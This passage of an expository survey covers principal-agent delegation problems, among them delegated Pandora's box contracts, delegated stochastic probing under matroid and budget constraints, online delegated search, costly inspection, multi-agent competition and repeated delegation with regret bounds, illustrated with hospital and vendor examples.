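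The vendor's index is 2 for A and 8 for B, so the hospital must offer 6 for A to make the vendor test it first. Without a payment, the hospital expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, now that testing costs it nothing. With the payment, it expects only 0.5 × (10 − 6) + 0.25 × 3 = 2.75. Its best contract therefore pays nothing, although it would expect 5 if it could refuse B.

If B earns the vendor 5 instead of 10, the gap is only 1. A payment of 1 for A then gives the hospital 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 5.25, which beats refusing B because the vendor still falls back on B when A fails. In this example, payment works better than refusal when the two sides nearly agree, but not when they disagree strongly.

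Under a linear contract, the hospital must pay the same share of the value for every prize. In the version where B earns the vendor 5, the smallest share that puts A first is 1/7. The hospital then expects about 4.93, which is less than 5.25 because it pays more than it needs to for A and also pays for B.

Hoefer and colleagues find the best share by following the agent's behaviour as the share rises from 0 to 1, which avoids checking all *n*! orders in which he could open *n* boxes. His behaviour can change only when two of his indices cross, when a prize becomes worth the same to him as the index of another box, or when an index passes through zero. Between these points, raising the share costs the principal more without changing what the agent does, so the best share must be at one of them.

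Each index is a convex function of the share, and its graph has at most 2*m* + 1 straight pieces if a box has *m* possible prizes. The number of points to check therefore grows no faster than *n*²*m*. At each point the agent may be indifferent between many plans, and Hoefer and colleagues find the one the principal prefers by solving further box problems. The whole computation takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a power of the problem's size.

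The best linear contract can still earn the principal far less than the best general contract. Hoefer and colleagues adapt a known family of examples in which it earns only 1/*n* as much. They can compute the best general contract efficiently in three cases, but the problem remains open in general.

Some agents gain nothing from the prizes themselves. According to the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), Postl found in 2004 a condition under which the principal loses nothing by delegating to such an agent when there are two boxes with equal costs. Hoefer and colleagues show that she never loses by delegating to such an agent. She pays the agent the amount by which a prize's value to her exceeds her reservation value for its box, and nothing if it falls below. In the example she pays 2 for either A or B and expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.25, the same as she would net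 by searching and paying the costs herself.

An agent who doesn't test has nothing to deliver, unlike the careless vendor in the earlier bonus example, so a payment that covers his average costs is enough. But he is then indifferent between all the options, and between working and not working, so the result depends on the convention that he does what the principal prefers.

Binary boxes are another solved case. The algorithm goes through the boxes in decreasing order of the index each has for the agent without payments, and determines whether to raise each box's index to match that of an earlier box. In the remaining case, the boxes are identically distributed and only one prize has value to the principal. Even then, the best contract may divide the boxes into two groups and pay different amounts for the same prize in each.

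These results all assume that the boxes are independent. *Sequential Contracts* (2024) studies a parallel model and finds that with correlated actions, even finding a contract within a constant factor of the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids* (2026) notes that this hardness also applies to linear contracts.

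### Choosing several options at once

Bechtel and Dughmi illustrate their model of delegated stochastic probing with a firm that hires a whole team through a recruitment agency. "Probing" a candidate means interviewing them. An outer constraint limits which sets of candidates the agency may interview, and an inner constraint limits which sets the firm may hire. The agency does not pay for each interview. It proposes a complete team, and each side's payoff is the sum of the values it gets from the team's members.

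They bound the loss in the same two steps that Kleinberg and Kleinberg used for a cap on tests. The principal first fixes a list of candidates that the outer constraint allows, then sets an acceptance rule for teams drawn from the list. Her guarantee is the product of the fractions she keeps at each step. For a single hire and a cap on interviews, the guarantee is again 31.6 per cent.

For larger teams, the guarantee depends on the inner constraint, and the easiest constraints to work with are matroids. A constraint is a matroid if every part of a permitted set is also permitted and if, whenever one permitted set is larger than another, some item from the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the constraint. For example, the hospital's constraint is a matroid if it may buy at most one software module for each department, or at most five modules in total.

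A budget constraint generally isn't a matroid. With 3 to spend, the hospital can buy one product costing 3 or a pair costing 1 and 2. The pair is the larger set, but adding either of its products to the one costing 3 would exceed the budget.

Bechtel and Dughmi obtained a guarantee of one quarter for matroids. Abdi and colleagues have since raised it to one half, which is the best possible even when the principal chooses only one option. Their rule sometimes forbids combinations the principal would want. Suppose she may choose any two of three items. Two are safe, each worth 1 to her and 2 to the agent. The third is worth 12 to her with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, and is always worth 1 to the agent. If she accepts any pair, he proposes the two safe items and she gets 2. If she accepts at most one safe item, and the risky one only when it is worth 12, he adds the risky one whenever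 he can because he still gains from a second item. She then expects 4, against a first best of 4.75.

The general rule divides the items into groups, then reserves places and sets a balanced threshold for each group. Using the new fraction in Bechtel and Dughmi's product also raises the guarantee from 15.8 to 31.6 per cent when both interviews and hires are subject to matroid constraints.

### Where delegation and prophet inequalities part ways

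The previous section treated the agent's choice as a sequence of arrivals, from his favourite option to his least favourite. With several options, this works if he can find his best set by going down the list and taking whatever still fits. Matroids are exactly the constraints for which this greedy procedure always gives the highest total. It can fail with the budget of 3. If the expensive product earns the vendor 5 and the cheaper ones earn him 4 and 3, the greedy procedure picks the expensive one, but the cheaper pair earns him 7.

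Kiarash Banihashem, Hajiaghayi, Piotr Krysta and Shin studied this difference in *Delegated Choice with Combinatorial Constraints* (2025). According to Hajiaghayi and Shin's summary, delegation and prophet inequalities correspond exactly if and only if the constraint is a matroid. Beyond matroids, the principal can do much better than the gambler. If the constraint requires only that every subset of a permitted set is also permitted, she can still secure a constant fraction of her first best, while the gambler can't.

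A made-up example shows why. The hospital may buy modules from only one of 1,000 software suites. Each suite has four modules, and each module works with probability 1/4 and is then worth 1. A gambler sees the modules one at a time, in a fixed order, and commits to a suite when he takes his first module. That module is worth at most 1, and at most three more are to come, each worth 1/4 on average, so he can't expect more than 1.75 in total. A prophet expects nearly 4, since there is a 98 per cent chance that all four modules work in at least one suite.

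The hospital also gets nearly 4 if it accepts only proposals with a total value of 4, because the vendor sees all the modules before he proposes and can offer a complete suite. The gambler can't follow the same rule because he must take the first module before he knows whether the others work. With larger suites, less reliable modules and enough suites to choose from, the prophet's expected value grows without limit while the gambler's stays below 2.

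Banihashem and his co-authors proved a guarantee of about 11 per cent for all such constraints. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) raised it to 29/70, or about 41.4 per cent, in *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds*. A single threshold on the proposal's total value guarantees 30 per cent, and choosing the best of a fixed family of more elaborate rules raises this to 41.4 per cent.

| Constraint on the chosen set | Bechtel and Dughmi's guarantee | Guarantee in 2026 |
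|---|---|---|
| One option | 50% | 50% |
| Matroid | 25% | 50% |
| Matching (pairs, such as staff and posts, with nobody in two pairs) | 18.4% | 41.4% |
| Budget | 8.6% | 41.4% |

When the chosen options must fit a budget, delegation cannot always guarantee half the value the hospital would expect if it chose for itself. In an example from Abdi and colleagues, the hospital has 3 to spend. A flagship product and a long shot each cost 3. The flagship is worth 10, and the long shot is worth 900 with probability 1/100. Module F costs 1 and module G costs 2, and each is worth 9 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing. Module H costs 2 and is always worth 3. The vendor likes the flagship best, then F with H, then F with G, and the long shot least. If the hospital chose for itself, it would expect a value of 20.22.

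If the hospital accepts the flagship, it always gets 10. If it refuses the flagship but accepts F with H, it gets 12 whenever F is good, even when F with G would have been worth 18. It expects at most 9 otherwise, so it averages at most 10. If it refuses that pair too, it gets 18 when F and G are both good and expects at most 9 otherwise, so it again averages at most 10. It would like to accept F with H only when G is bad, but it can't tell G's value from the proposal. The best acceptance rule therefore keeps about 49.5 per cent. With a larger family of examples, Abdi and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee more than about 48.1 per cent, even if the rule is randomized and the principal knows what every option is worth to the agent.

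## Online search, where each option must be taken or lost

So far the agent has been able to go back to any option he found earlier. A recruitment agency often can't, because a candidate it doesn't put forward this week may take another job. *Delegated online search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) adapts Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model to this situation. Its examples are head-hunters and financial consultants, whose best investment openings arise at short notice and soon expire. The principal can no longer count on half of the first best, which she can secure when the agent compares all his draws before proposing.

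The search lasts up to *n* rounds. In each round the agent sees one option, drawn independently from a distribution that both sides know. The distribution may differ between rounds. As before, the option is worth *x* to the principal and *y* to the agent, and both sides get zero if the principal refuses a proposal. The agent either proposes the option or loses it permanently, and his first proposal ends the search. Before the first round, the principal commits to an acceptance probability for every option in every round, so she may accept an option in round 3 that she would refuse in round 7.

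The first best here is what the principal would expect if she searched the same rounds herself and lost every option she passed over. By the prophet inequality, that is at least half of what she would expect if she could see all the options before choosing.

The agent finds his best response by working backwards. In the last round he has nothing to wait for, so he proposes anything she might accept. In any earlier round, proposing an option brings him *φy* on average, where *φ* is the probability that she accepts it. Waiting brings him whatever he expects from the remaining rounds. If *V*ᵢ is his expected payoff at the start of round *i*, then

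*V*ᵢ = E[max(*φy*, *V*ᵢ₊₁)],

with *V*ₙ₊₁ = 0. He proposes when *φy* is at least *V*ᵢ₊₁. What she promises to accept late in the search therefore determines what he proposes early on.

### A two-round example

Braun and colleagues illustrate the problem with two rounds:

| Round | Probability | Worth to principal | Worth to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4 | 2 |
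| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |

If the principal did the search herself, she would take the 8 when it appeared and otherwise wait for a guaranteed 4. Her expected value would be 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.

Suppose she delegates and accepts the 8 and both late options. Waiting is then worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 16 = 5.5 to the agent, while the first round can bring him only 3. He therefore passes up the 8 whenever it appears, and she gets 4. He would do the same if she refused the late option that is worth 2 to him, because the chance of getting 16 is by itself worth 4 to him, which is still more than 3.

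She does better if she refuses the late option that the agent prizes. Waiting is then worth only 1.5 to him, so he proposes the 8 when he sees it. She expects 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 0.75 × 4 = 4.25, which is the most she can get from a rule that accepts or refuses each option outright. She loses the other 0.75 when the 8 doesn't appear and the late option is the one she has ruled out.

A lottery recovers some of this loss. If she accepts the prized option 37.5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth exactly 3 to the agent. Under the usual assumption that he breaks ties in her favour, he still proposes the 8, and she expects about 4.53. If he could see both options before proposing, she could accept the 8 and both late options and expect 4.75, because he would pass over the 8 only when the 16 had turned up.

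### How the loss grows with the number of rounds

With more rounds, the agent has more reason to wait for an option it prefers. Braun and colleagues prove that with *n* rounds, the principal keeps only a fraction of order 1/*n* in the worst case.

The proof uses an example that can be described in terms of hiring. A hospital needs an engineer, and an agency meets one candidate a week for *n* weeks. Each candidate is suitable with probability 1/*n*. A suitable candidate is worth 1 to the hospital and an unsuitable one is worth 0. The agency's fee for each candidate is independent of suitability and takes one of *n* equally likely levels, each *n*⁴ times the one below. If the hospital searched for itself, it would take the first suitable candidate and would find one at least 63 per cent of the time.

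Suppose the hospital would, with probability at least 1/*n*, accept a suitable candidate at some fee level in a late week. Such a candidate appears that week with probability 1/*n*², so by waiting the agency has at least a 1/*n*³ chance of earning the fee. Because the fee is *n*⁴ times the next one down, that chance is worth more to the agency than any lower fee now. The agency will therefore not propose anyone at a lower level in any earlier week.

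From one week to the next, the levels that the hospital can usefully accept may only stay the same or fall. With four weeks and four levels, one such rule looks like this:

| Week | Lowest fee | Second | Third | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse | accept |
| 2 | refuse | refuse | accept | accept |
| 3 | refuse | refuse | accept | refuse |
| 4 | accept | accept | accept | refuse |

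The accepted combinations form a staircase with at most 2*n* − 1 steps, here 7 of the 16 combinations. This rule gives the hospital a suitable engineer about 38 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent if it searched for itself. With 100 weeks, the staircase covers at most 199 of 10,000 combinations, each of which turns up with probability 1 in 10,000. Combinations that the hospital accepts with a probability below 1/*n* add at most another 1/*n* in total, so the hospital's chance of getting a suitable engineer is below 3 per cent, against 63 per cent if it searched for itself.

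Refusing late candidates doesn't solve the problem. To make the agency propose a low-fee candidate early, the hospital has to refuse every candidate with a higher fee in every later week, and the suitable ones it turns away are worth just as much as the one it hopes to get. The hospital loses out only because the agency can't return to candidates it has passed over. If the agency could meet all 100 candidates before proposing one, the hospital could accept anyone suitable and lose nothing.

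### One round, lookahead and repeated proposals

The principal can always secure at least 1/*n* of what her own search would bring on average by accepting proposals in only one round. She picks the round with the highest average *x*, which she can do without knowing anything about *y*, and accepts whatever the agent proposes in it. The agent has no reason not to propose that round's option, since he gets nothing in any other round. Her own search could not bring her more on average than the sum of the *n* averages, and the highest of them is at least 1/*n* of that sum.

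If the agent can see *k* rounds ahead in a search of *n* rounds, the principal's guarantee rises to order *k*/*n*. She divides the search into blocks of *k* + 1 rounds and accepts proposals only in the most valuable block. The agent can see every option in that block when it begins, so she can use the threshold rule for an agent who compares all his draws. With 100 rounds and a lookahead of 9, there are ten blocks. The best block holds at least a tenth of the value and the threshold keeps half of that, so she is guaranteed at least 5 per cent of the value.

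Letting the agent make up to *k* proposals has a similar effect, but for a different reason. The principal chooses a window of *k* rounds and commits to refusing all later proposals if the agent lets any round in the window pass without proposing. He therefore proposes every option in the window, and she chooses among them as if she were searching herself. This again secures a fraction of order *k*/*n*. With *n* proposals, she sees every option and loses nothing by delegating.

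Braun and colleagues show that, in general, neither guarantee can be improved by more than a constant factor, though for repeated proposals they prove this only for rules without lotteries. Lookahead and extra proposals therefore help a lot only if they cover a large share of the search.

### When the agent's payoffs vary less

The hiring case depends on an absurd range of fees. With 100 levels, the highest is 10⁷⁹² times the lowest. Braun and colleagues therefore also look for guarantees that depend on the spread of the agent's payoffs and hold for any number of rounds. They write *α* for his highest possible payoff divided by his lowest, so *α* is 8 in the two-round example. If the principal can see *y* when he proposes, she can secure a fraction of order

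log log *α* / log *α*.

Their algorithm looks for a group of options that are valuable to her and similar enough for the agent that he will propose the first one he meets. It first ranks every combination of round and option by *x* and keeps the best ones, stopping just before their total probability reaches one half. If the next option in the ranking would contribute more on average than all of these together, it keeps only that one.

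The algorithm then sorts the remaining options into classes within which *y* varies by at most a factor of 2. Starting from the highest *y*, it merges neighbouring classes into a bin for as long as

(highest *y* in the bin) × (total probability of the bin) ≤ (lowest *y* in the bin).

The left side is the most the agent could expect from waiting for another option in the same bin. As long as the inequality holds, he does best to propose the first option he sees from that bin. When adding the next class would violate the inequality, the algorithm starts a new bin. The principal accepts only options from the bin that is worth most to her.

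In the two-round example, the 8 option and the option the agent prizes can't be in the same bin, because the agent would do better to wait than to take the 8 option. Taking it earns him only 3, while the chance of getting the prized option alone makes waiting worth 16 × 0.25 = 4 to him.

With *ℓ* bins, this rule secures at least 1/(8*ℓ*) of the expected value of the best option. The first step keeps at least a quarter of the value, and choosing one bin keeps at least 1/*ℓ* of that. An earlier option from the bin ends the search at most half of the time, so the rule secures at least half of what remains.

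Few bins are needed because an unlikely bin can cover a wide range of payoffs. A bin with total probability *p* can cover payoffs that differ by a factor of about 1/*p*. The *ℓ* bins have a total probability of at most one half, so a typical bin covers a factor of order *ℓ*, and together they cover a factor of roughly *ℓ* to the power *ℓ*. Since the combined factor can't greatly exceed *α*, the number of bins is at most of order log *α* / log log *α*.

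For *α* equal to one million, nine bins are always enough, so the principal keeps at least 1/72 of the value however long the search lasts. This guarantee is still weak, and the simple rule of accepting a single round gives a better one whenever there are fewer than 72 rounds. But no algorithm can improve on the order of magnitude, because in the hiring case log log *α* / log *α* is itself of order 1/*n*.

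The problem is simpler when the agent's payoff has only a few possible values, as when an agency charges one of three fixed commissions. The hospital can then choose to accept candidates at only one commission. The agency gains nothing by waiting for another candidate at the same commission, so it proposes the first acceptable one. With *β* possible payoffs, this rule secures at least 1/(8*β*), or about 4 per cent for three commissions.

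### When the two sides roughly agree

A wide range of payoffs does little harm if the agent earns most from the options that are best for the principal. Braun and colleagues measure misalignment by *γ*, the largest value of *x*/*y* among the options divided by the smallest. If *γ* is 1, the two sides' payoffs are proportional and the agent searches exactly as the principal would. In the two-round example, *x*/*y* runs from 1/4 to 8/3, so *γ* is about 10.7.

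If the principal accepts everything, she gets at least 1/*γ* of the first best. When *γ* is large, she can do much better by grouping the options so that *x*/*y* varies by at most a factor of 2 within each group, and accepting only options from the best group. The agent still waits for options he likes, but within that group he likes nearly the same ones as she does, so she gets at least half of what she would get by searching the group herself. With *γ* equal to 1,000, ten groups are enough, so she is guaranteed at least 5 per cent of the first best, compared with 0.1 per cent from accepting everything.

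The number of groups grows with log *γ*, so the guarantee is of order 1/log *γ*. The hiring case shows that no rule can guarantee more than order log log *γ* / log *γ*. Braun and colleagues do not close the gap between these two bounds.

### When the principal cannot see the agent's payoff

All the rules based on bins and groups require the principal to see *y* when the agent makes a proposal. If she couldn't see *y* in the two-round example, she couldn't tell the late options apart, and the best she could expect would fall from 4.25 to 4.

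The loss can be far larger. Suppose each of 1,000 rounds brings a good option with probability 1/1,000, worth 1 to the principal. For the agent, 99 per cent of good options are worth 2 and 1 per cent are worth 10,000. If the principal accepts both kinds throughout, the agent holds out for the rare kind until only about 20 rounds remain, and she gets a good option about 3 per cent of the time. Closing the search earlier doesn't help, because he then holds out until shortly before the new deadline. But if she could see *y*, she could refuse the rare kind and get a good option about 63 per cent of the time, almost as often as if she did the search herself.

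Seeing *y* made little difference in the earlier example with uniform values, but when options expire, the principal needs *y* to work out which late options would make the agent wait.

Braun and colleagues distinguish a principal who knows the distribution of *y* from one who knows only its spread *α*. A principal who knows only *α* can adopt a rule of accepting only her best options, up to a total probability of 1/(2*α*). The agent then has no reason to pass up one of these options and wait for another, even if the other would pay him *α* times as much. This rule secures at least 1/(8*α*), and no rule can secure more than order 1/*α*, because the agent's payoffs might jump in a round she can't predict.

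The table gives the orders of magnitude, leaving out constant factors:

| What the principal knows about *y* | No limit on payoffs | Spread *α* | *β* different payoffs | Misalignment *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, and *y* of the proposal | 1/*n* | log log *α* / log *α* | 1/*β* | between 1/log *γ* and log log *γ* / log *γ* |
| Distribution only | 1/*n* | between 1/(√*α* log *α*) and 1/√*α* | 1/*n* | between 1/*γ* and 1/√*γ* |
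| Neither | 1/*n* | 1/*α* | 1/*n* | 1/*γ* |

Hiding the agent's payoffs from the principal hurts her even more when some options are worth nothing to him. If she can see his payoff *y*, she can put these options in a separate bin, and her guarantee keeps the same order. If she can't, her guarantee may fall to order 1/*n* even when his payoffs can only be 0 or 1, because he won't propose an option that earns him nothing while he still has a chance of getting 1.

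### Related and later work

Before this model, Hahn, Hoefer and Rann Smorodinsky studied the secretary problem, in which options arrive in random order and the searcher must take each one or lose it. In their version, the informed party makes the commitment and tries to influence the person who decides, so the roles differ from those in delegation.

Most later research does not study models in which options expire, and none of the ten entries in Hajiaghayi and Shin's reading list has such a model. *Sequential Contracts* lets the agent deliver an option he found earlier, as do Hoefer and colleagues. Abdi and colleagues let him see every value before he proposes.

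"Online" has another meaning in *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023), where the principal deals with the same agent over many rounds and the agent doesn't lose a solution by failing to propose it at once. The principal doesn't know the distribution of solutions, but she learns about it by changing her eligible set. In some versions, her average loss per round, compared with the best fixed eligible set, shrinks towards zero.

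Braun and colleagues compare each rule with what the principal would get by searching herself. They leave open how to find a rule close to the best one for given distributions. The choice of rule can matter even when every rule falls far short of that benchmark. In the hiring case with 100 weeks, accepting candidates in only one week gives the hospital a 1 per cent chance of a suitable engineer, while a good staircase rule gives it nearly 2 per cent.

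## What the principal must know and be able to check

The guarantee of one half for an agent who compares all his options assumes that the principal can verify what his proposal is worth to her and knows the distribution of what he might find. Many principals meet neither condition. For example, a hospital buying its first classifier needs labelled records and doctors' time to test it fairly, and has little idea what vendors can supply.

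### Ruling options out in advance

In *Simple Delegated Choice*, the principal verifies nothing. She announces a menu of actions, and the agent takes the one he likes best. Each action is worth a random amount *v* to her, which only the agent observes. It is worth *v* + *b* to him, where *b* is a fixed bias that she knows. This model fits cases where both sides care about quality but disagree about cost. If a hospital's doctors choose the software and the hospital pays, the doctors care only about quality, while the hospital cares about quality minus price. The bias is then the price, which the hospital can look up.

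Suppose a vendor has ten products, and each suits the hospital's patients with probability 1/10, independently of the others. A suitable product is worth 1 to the hospital and an unsuitable one is worth nothing. The vendor's margins are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, so a higher margin always outweighs a better fit for him. Whichever products the hospital puts on the menu, he delivers the one with the highest margin, and the hospital's expected value is 0.1. If the hospital could see which products were suitable, it would get a suitable one 65 per cent of the time. It would do just as well if it could check only the product he offers, because it could refuse an unsuitable one. The whole loss therefore comes from the missing check. With *n* products, each suitable with probability 1/*n*, the hospital gets only a fraction of order 1/*n* of what it would get with the check.

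Since no menu can come close to the first best, *Simple Delegated Choice* compares rules with the best menu instead. Finding that menu is NP-hard even when the values are independent, but the principal can use a simpler rule and allow every action whose bias is below some limit, which for the doctors means a price cap. She has at most *n* limits to try, and the best one always gives her at least a third of what the best menu would.

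To see why, let *B* be the highest bias on the best menu. The agent can always take the action with that bias, so he never ends up with less than *B*. If he picks an action with a smaller bias *b*, it must be worth at least *B* − *b* to the principal. Her payoff from the best menu is therefore the gap *B* − *b*, which averages *G*, plus a surplus.

A cap at *B* secures the surplus. The agent has at least the same choice as before, so he is no worse off, and he cannot pick an action with a bias above *B*.

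A cap at *B* − *G*/2 guarantees the principal at least half of the gap *G*. It may allow actions that were not on the best menu. If these tempt the agent, they must give him at least *B*, so the principal gets at least *G*/2. If they don't, he makes the same choice as from the best menu whenever the cap allows it, and the choices the cap rules out account for at most half of *G*. The best menu is worth at most the first cap's payoff plus twice this one's, so the better of the two caps gives her at least a third of that value.

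The argument requires the values to be independent. Otherwise, the agent might choose the extra actions exactly when the good ones are valuable. The argument also fails if the agent has an alternative of random value that the principal can't forbid, such as buying elsewhere. The best cap may then secure only a fraction of order 1/*n* of what the best menu would, but only when the best menu relies on extremely rare, extremely large values.

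### Paying to inspect a proposal

*Delegation with Costly Inspection* covers the case between free verification and no verification. The principal can pay a cost *c*, which differs by option, to learn an option's value. She may also inspect options the agent didn't propose, or adopt an option without inspecting it. The agent may lie about what he proposes. Earlier models assume that a lie would be discovered once she adopted the proposal and that the agent would suffer for it later, which is less plausible for a one-off purchase.

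The agent can save the principal a great deal of inspection. Suppose there are 100 options, each worth 100 to her with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing, and an inspection costs 1. If she searches alone, the average value she finds per inspection only equals its cost, so she can do no better than adopt an option at random, which is worth 1 on average. If she commits to inspecting one proposal and rejecting it if it is worthless, the agent proposes a good option whenever he has one, because the inspection would expose a lie. At least one option is good about 63 per cent of the time, and she then nets 99, so she gains about 63 on average.

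But the principal shouldn't always inspect. If the only option is certain to be worth 1 and costs 1 to inspect, inspecting it leaves her with 0, while adopting it unseen gives her 1.

In the mechanism from *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, the principal chooses between these two courses. Let *A* be the highest average value of any option, and let *B* now be the expected value of the best option net of its own inspection cost, with the net value counted as zero if the cost is higher. The principal can adopt the option with the highest average value without inspecting it, which gives her *A* on average. Or she can ask for one proposal, inspect it and accept it if its value minus its inspection cost clears a threshold. By the prophet inequality, a suitable threshold gives her at least *B*/2 on average. She takes the first course if *A* is at least *B*/2 and the second otherwise.

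The benchmark changes again, this time to the best deterministic mechanism the principal could have used. If every inspection costs more than any option could be worth, she can't secure a fixed fraction of the first best, just as she couldn't with the vendor's ten products. Since she doesn't know what the agent gains from each option, her mechanism and the benchmark are both evaluated against the agent whose preferences are worst for her.

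If consulting the agent is free, even the best mechanism can't guarantee the principal more than *A* + *B*. This bound comes from an agent who always prefers the options that are cheapest to inspect, whatever they are worth. When the principal adopts an option without inspecting it or anything at least as expensive to inspect, the agent's choice gives her no information about its value, so such adoptions bring at most *A* on average. In all other cases she has paid at least the adopted option's own inspection cost, so they bring at most *B*. The larger of *A* and *B*/2 is always at least a third of *A* + *B*, which gives the guarantee of one third. The guarantee rises to one half if all inspections cost the same.

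The factor of one third is exact for this mechanism, but the example that proves it depends on a crude comparison. In one version, two long shots are each worth 100 with probability 1/100 and are free to inspect. A third option is certain to be worth 1 and costs 1 to inspect. The best plan is to inspect both long shots and, if neither pays off, take the third option without inspecting it, which brings 2.97 on average. The mechanism compares *A* = 1 with *B*/2 = 0.995, adopts the third option at once and gets 1. A threshold would actually bring 1.99 on average here, so a principal who compared *A* with that figure would use the threshold and get two thirds of the 2.97 benchmark.

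Consulting the agent may also cost something. If the fee is a fraction *α* of *B*, with *α* below one half, the guarantee becomes

(1 − 2*α*) / (3 − 4*α*),

which is a quarter when *α* is 1/4 and vanishes as *α* approaches one half. If the fee is so high that *B* minus the fee is less than she would net by searching alone, she can do without the agent and keep about half of the benchmark. Whether she can secure a constant fraction between these two ranges is an open problem.

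### Why one agent defeats a rule that ignores the distribution

Suppose verification is free but the principal doesn't know the distribution. No fixed threshold guarantees her any fraction of the first best, as the earlier example with a threshold of 5 showed, and lotteries don't help either. Suppose she accepts a proposal of value *x* with probability *q*(*x*), and this guarantees her at least a fraction *β* of the first best in every case. Since all the options might be worth exactly *x*, *q*(*x*) must be at least *β* for every *x*, however small.

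Now suppose the agent has one option worth 1 to the principal and another worth a million, and he earns more than 1/*β* times as much from the first. He proposes the first even if she would accept it only with probability *β* and the second for certain, so she gets at most 1 instead of a million. Seeing the agent's payoff *y* doesn't help, because the same argument applies to every pair of *x* and *y*.

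### Letting agents compete

A principal can use a second agent instead of a threshold. In *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023), each of several agents proposes one of his own options. The principal takes the proposal worth most to her, and only the agent who made it earns anything.

Suppose two vendors know what the other has to offer:

| Vendor | Worth to hospital | Profit to vendor |
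|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 1 |
| North | 7 | 2 |
| North | 4 | 5 |
| South | 6 | 1 |
| South | 3 | 4 |

If North were the only vendor and the hospital accepted anything, North would propose the product worth 4. With South in the market, that proposal would lose to South's product worth 6. North therefore proposes the product worth 7, the most profitable one that South can't beat, and the hospital gets it without having set any standard. The hospital doesn't get the product worth 9, because North only needs to beat South.

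Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that, in general, the principal gets at least the second-highest value among the agents' best options, even if she doesn't know the distribution. In the earlier case of ten options with uniform values, the principal got 0.5 from a single agent without a threshold and 0.83 with the best fixed threshold, against a first best of 0.91. If the ten options are instead split evenly between vendors, the hospital can count on at least 0.76 with two vendors and 0.81 with five.

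This guarantee is weak if one agent has much better options than the rest. If South's best product were worth only 2, North could go back to proposing the 4. If all agents draw the same number of options from the same distribution, on a scale from 0 to *L*, the average loss is at most *L*/2 for two agents, and this bound falls towards 37 per cent of *L* as the number of agents grows.

The agents must also be able to see each other's options. Suppose each vendor knows only the distribution of its rivals' products, and profits most from the product worth least to the hospital. If that product earns the vendor a thousand times as much as any other, even a 1 per cent chance of selling it is worth more than a certain sale of a product the hospital would prefer. If every vendor therefore offers its worst product, the hospital gets only the best of those. Drawing lots between equal proposals can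 weaken competition for the same reason, so the principal should settle ties by a fixed rule.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues find a more hopeful case with hidden options, in which the agents' payoffs are independent of the principal's and all values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If every agent proposes whichever of his options is best for the principal, she gets the first best. But this is only an approximate equilibrium. With many agents, the proof allows an agent to gain up to about 0.39 by proposing something else, when the most he can ever earn is 1, so it gives little reason to expect agents to behave this way.

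Competition also helps a principal who does know the distribution. According to Hajiaghayi and Shin, *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2025) shows that her share of the first best approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. The agents in that model can't see each other's options, but their sets of options must be similar.

### Learning from repeated dealings

A principal with only one agent may still learn what he can offer by dealing with him many times. Hajiaghayi and colleagues study this repeated delegation and measure the principal's regret, her total shortfall over *T* rounds compared with the best fixed eligible set. The comparison assumes that, given that set, the agent would propose his favourite eligible option in every round.

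The easiest case is a short-sighted agent, who cares only about the current round and has the same *K* options each time. The principal accepts anything in the first round, then demands something better than the last proposal in each later round. Each round rules out at least one option, so after about *K* rounds the agent has nothing acceptable left to propose, and the principal settles on the best option she has seen. If values lie between 0 and 1, her regret is at most of order *K*, however many rounds there are.

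For large *K*, the principal can use a faster method from the problem of a seller learning what a buyer is willing to pay. The agent makes a proposal if his best option clears the threshold, just as a buyer accepts a price if he values the item at least that much. The principal can therefore choose which thresholds to try with a known pricing algorithm, whose regret is of order log log *T* and so grows very slowly with *T*.

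If the options' values change randomly from round to round, there is no single best option. The principal can instead treat the choice among a grid of thresholds as a multi-armed bandit problem, trying them out to learn which pays best. Her regret over *T* rounds is of order √(*T* log *T*), so her average loss per round still shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that her expected payoff has a single peak as the threshold varies.

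A far-sighted agent is harder to learn from, because he may hide a good option to stop the principal from demanding it later. Suppose the vendor supplies the hospital every month. His ordinary product is worth 1 to the hospital and earns him 1, while a better one is worth 2 and earns him only 0.1. Once the hospital has seen the better product, it will accept nothing else. To find out whether a better product exists, the hospital has to refuse the ordinary product for a while.

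If the vendor values each month's profit at 90 per cent of the previous month's, revealing the better product is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 to him. If he instead holds out for *m* months and then sells the ordinary product indefinitely, he gets 10 × 0.9^*m*, which stays above 1 until *m* reaches 22. The hospital must therefore commit to refusing the ordinary product for 22 months, and it gets nothing in that time if the better one doesn't exist. If the better product earned the vendor only 0.01 a month, the hospital would need to refuse for 44 months. With the original profit of 0.1 a month, a vendor who doesn't discount the future at all will wait through any refusal shorter than nine tenths of the relationship.

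Hajiaghayi and colleagues make the agent more truthful by delaying the principal's reaction. She commits to ignoring what she learns from a proposal for a set number of rounds, so that any later benefit from hiding an option is worth less to him than the profit he would give up now. If *γ* is the factor by which he discounts each round and *y*ₘᵢₙ is the least he can earn from any option, her regret is of order

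*T*ᵧ log(*T*ᵧ/*y*ₘᵢₙ) + log *T*, where *T*ᵧ = 1/(1 − *γ*).

This applies when the options stay the same from round to round, and she must know *y*ₘᵢₙ to choose the delay. With random values, the regret is again mainly of order √(*T* log *T*), under further assumptions about how the two sides' payoffs are related.

No algorithm can prevent regret from growing in proportion to *T* if the agent doesn't discount, or if he might earn as little as *e*^(−*T*) from an option. If the principal has no lower bound on the agent's profit, she can still do well when his options lie close together and similar options earn him similar amounts. Her regret then includes a term *dT*, where *d* is the spacing between options, so an agent with many options is easier to learn from than one with a few.

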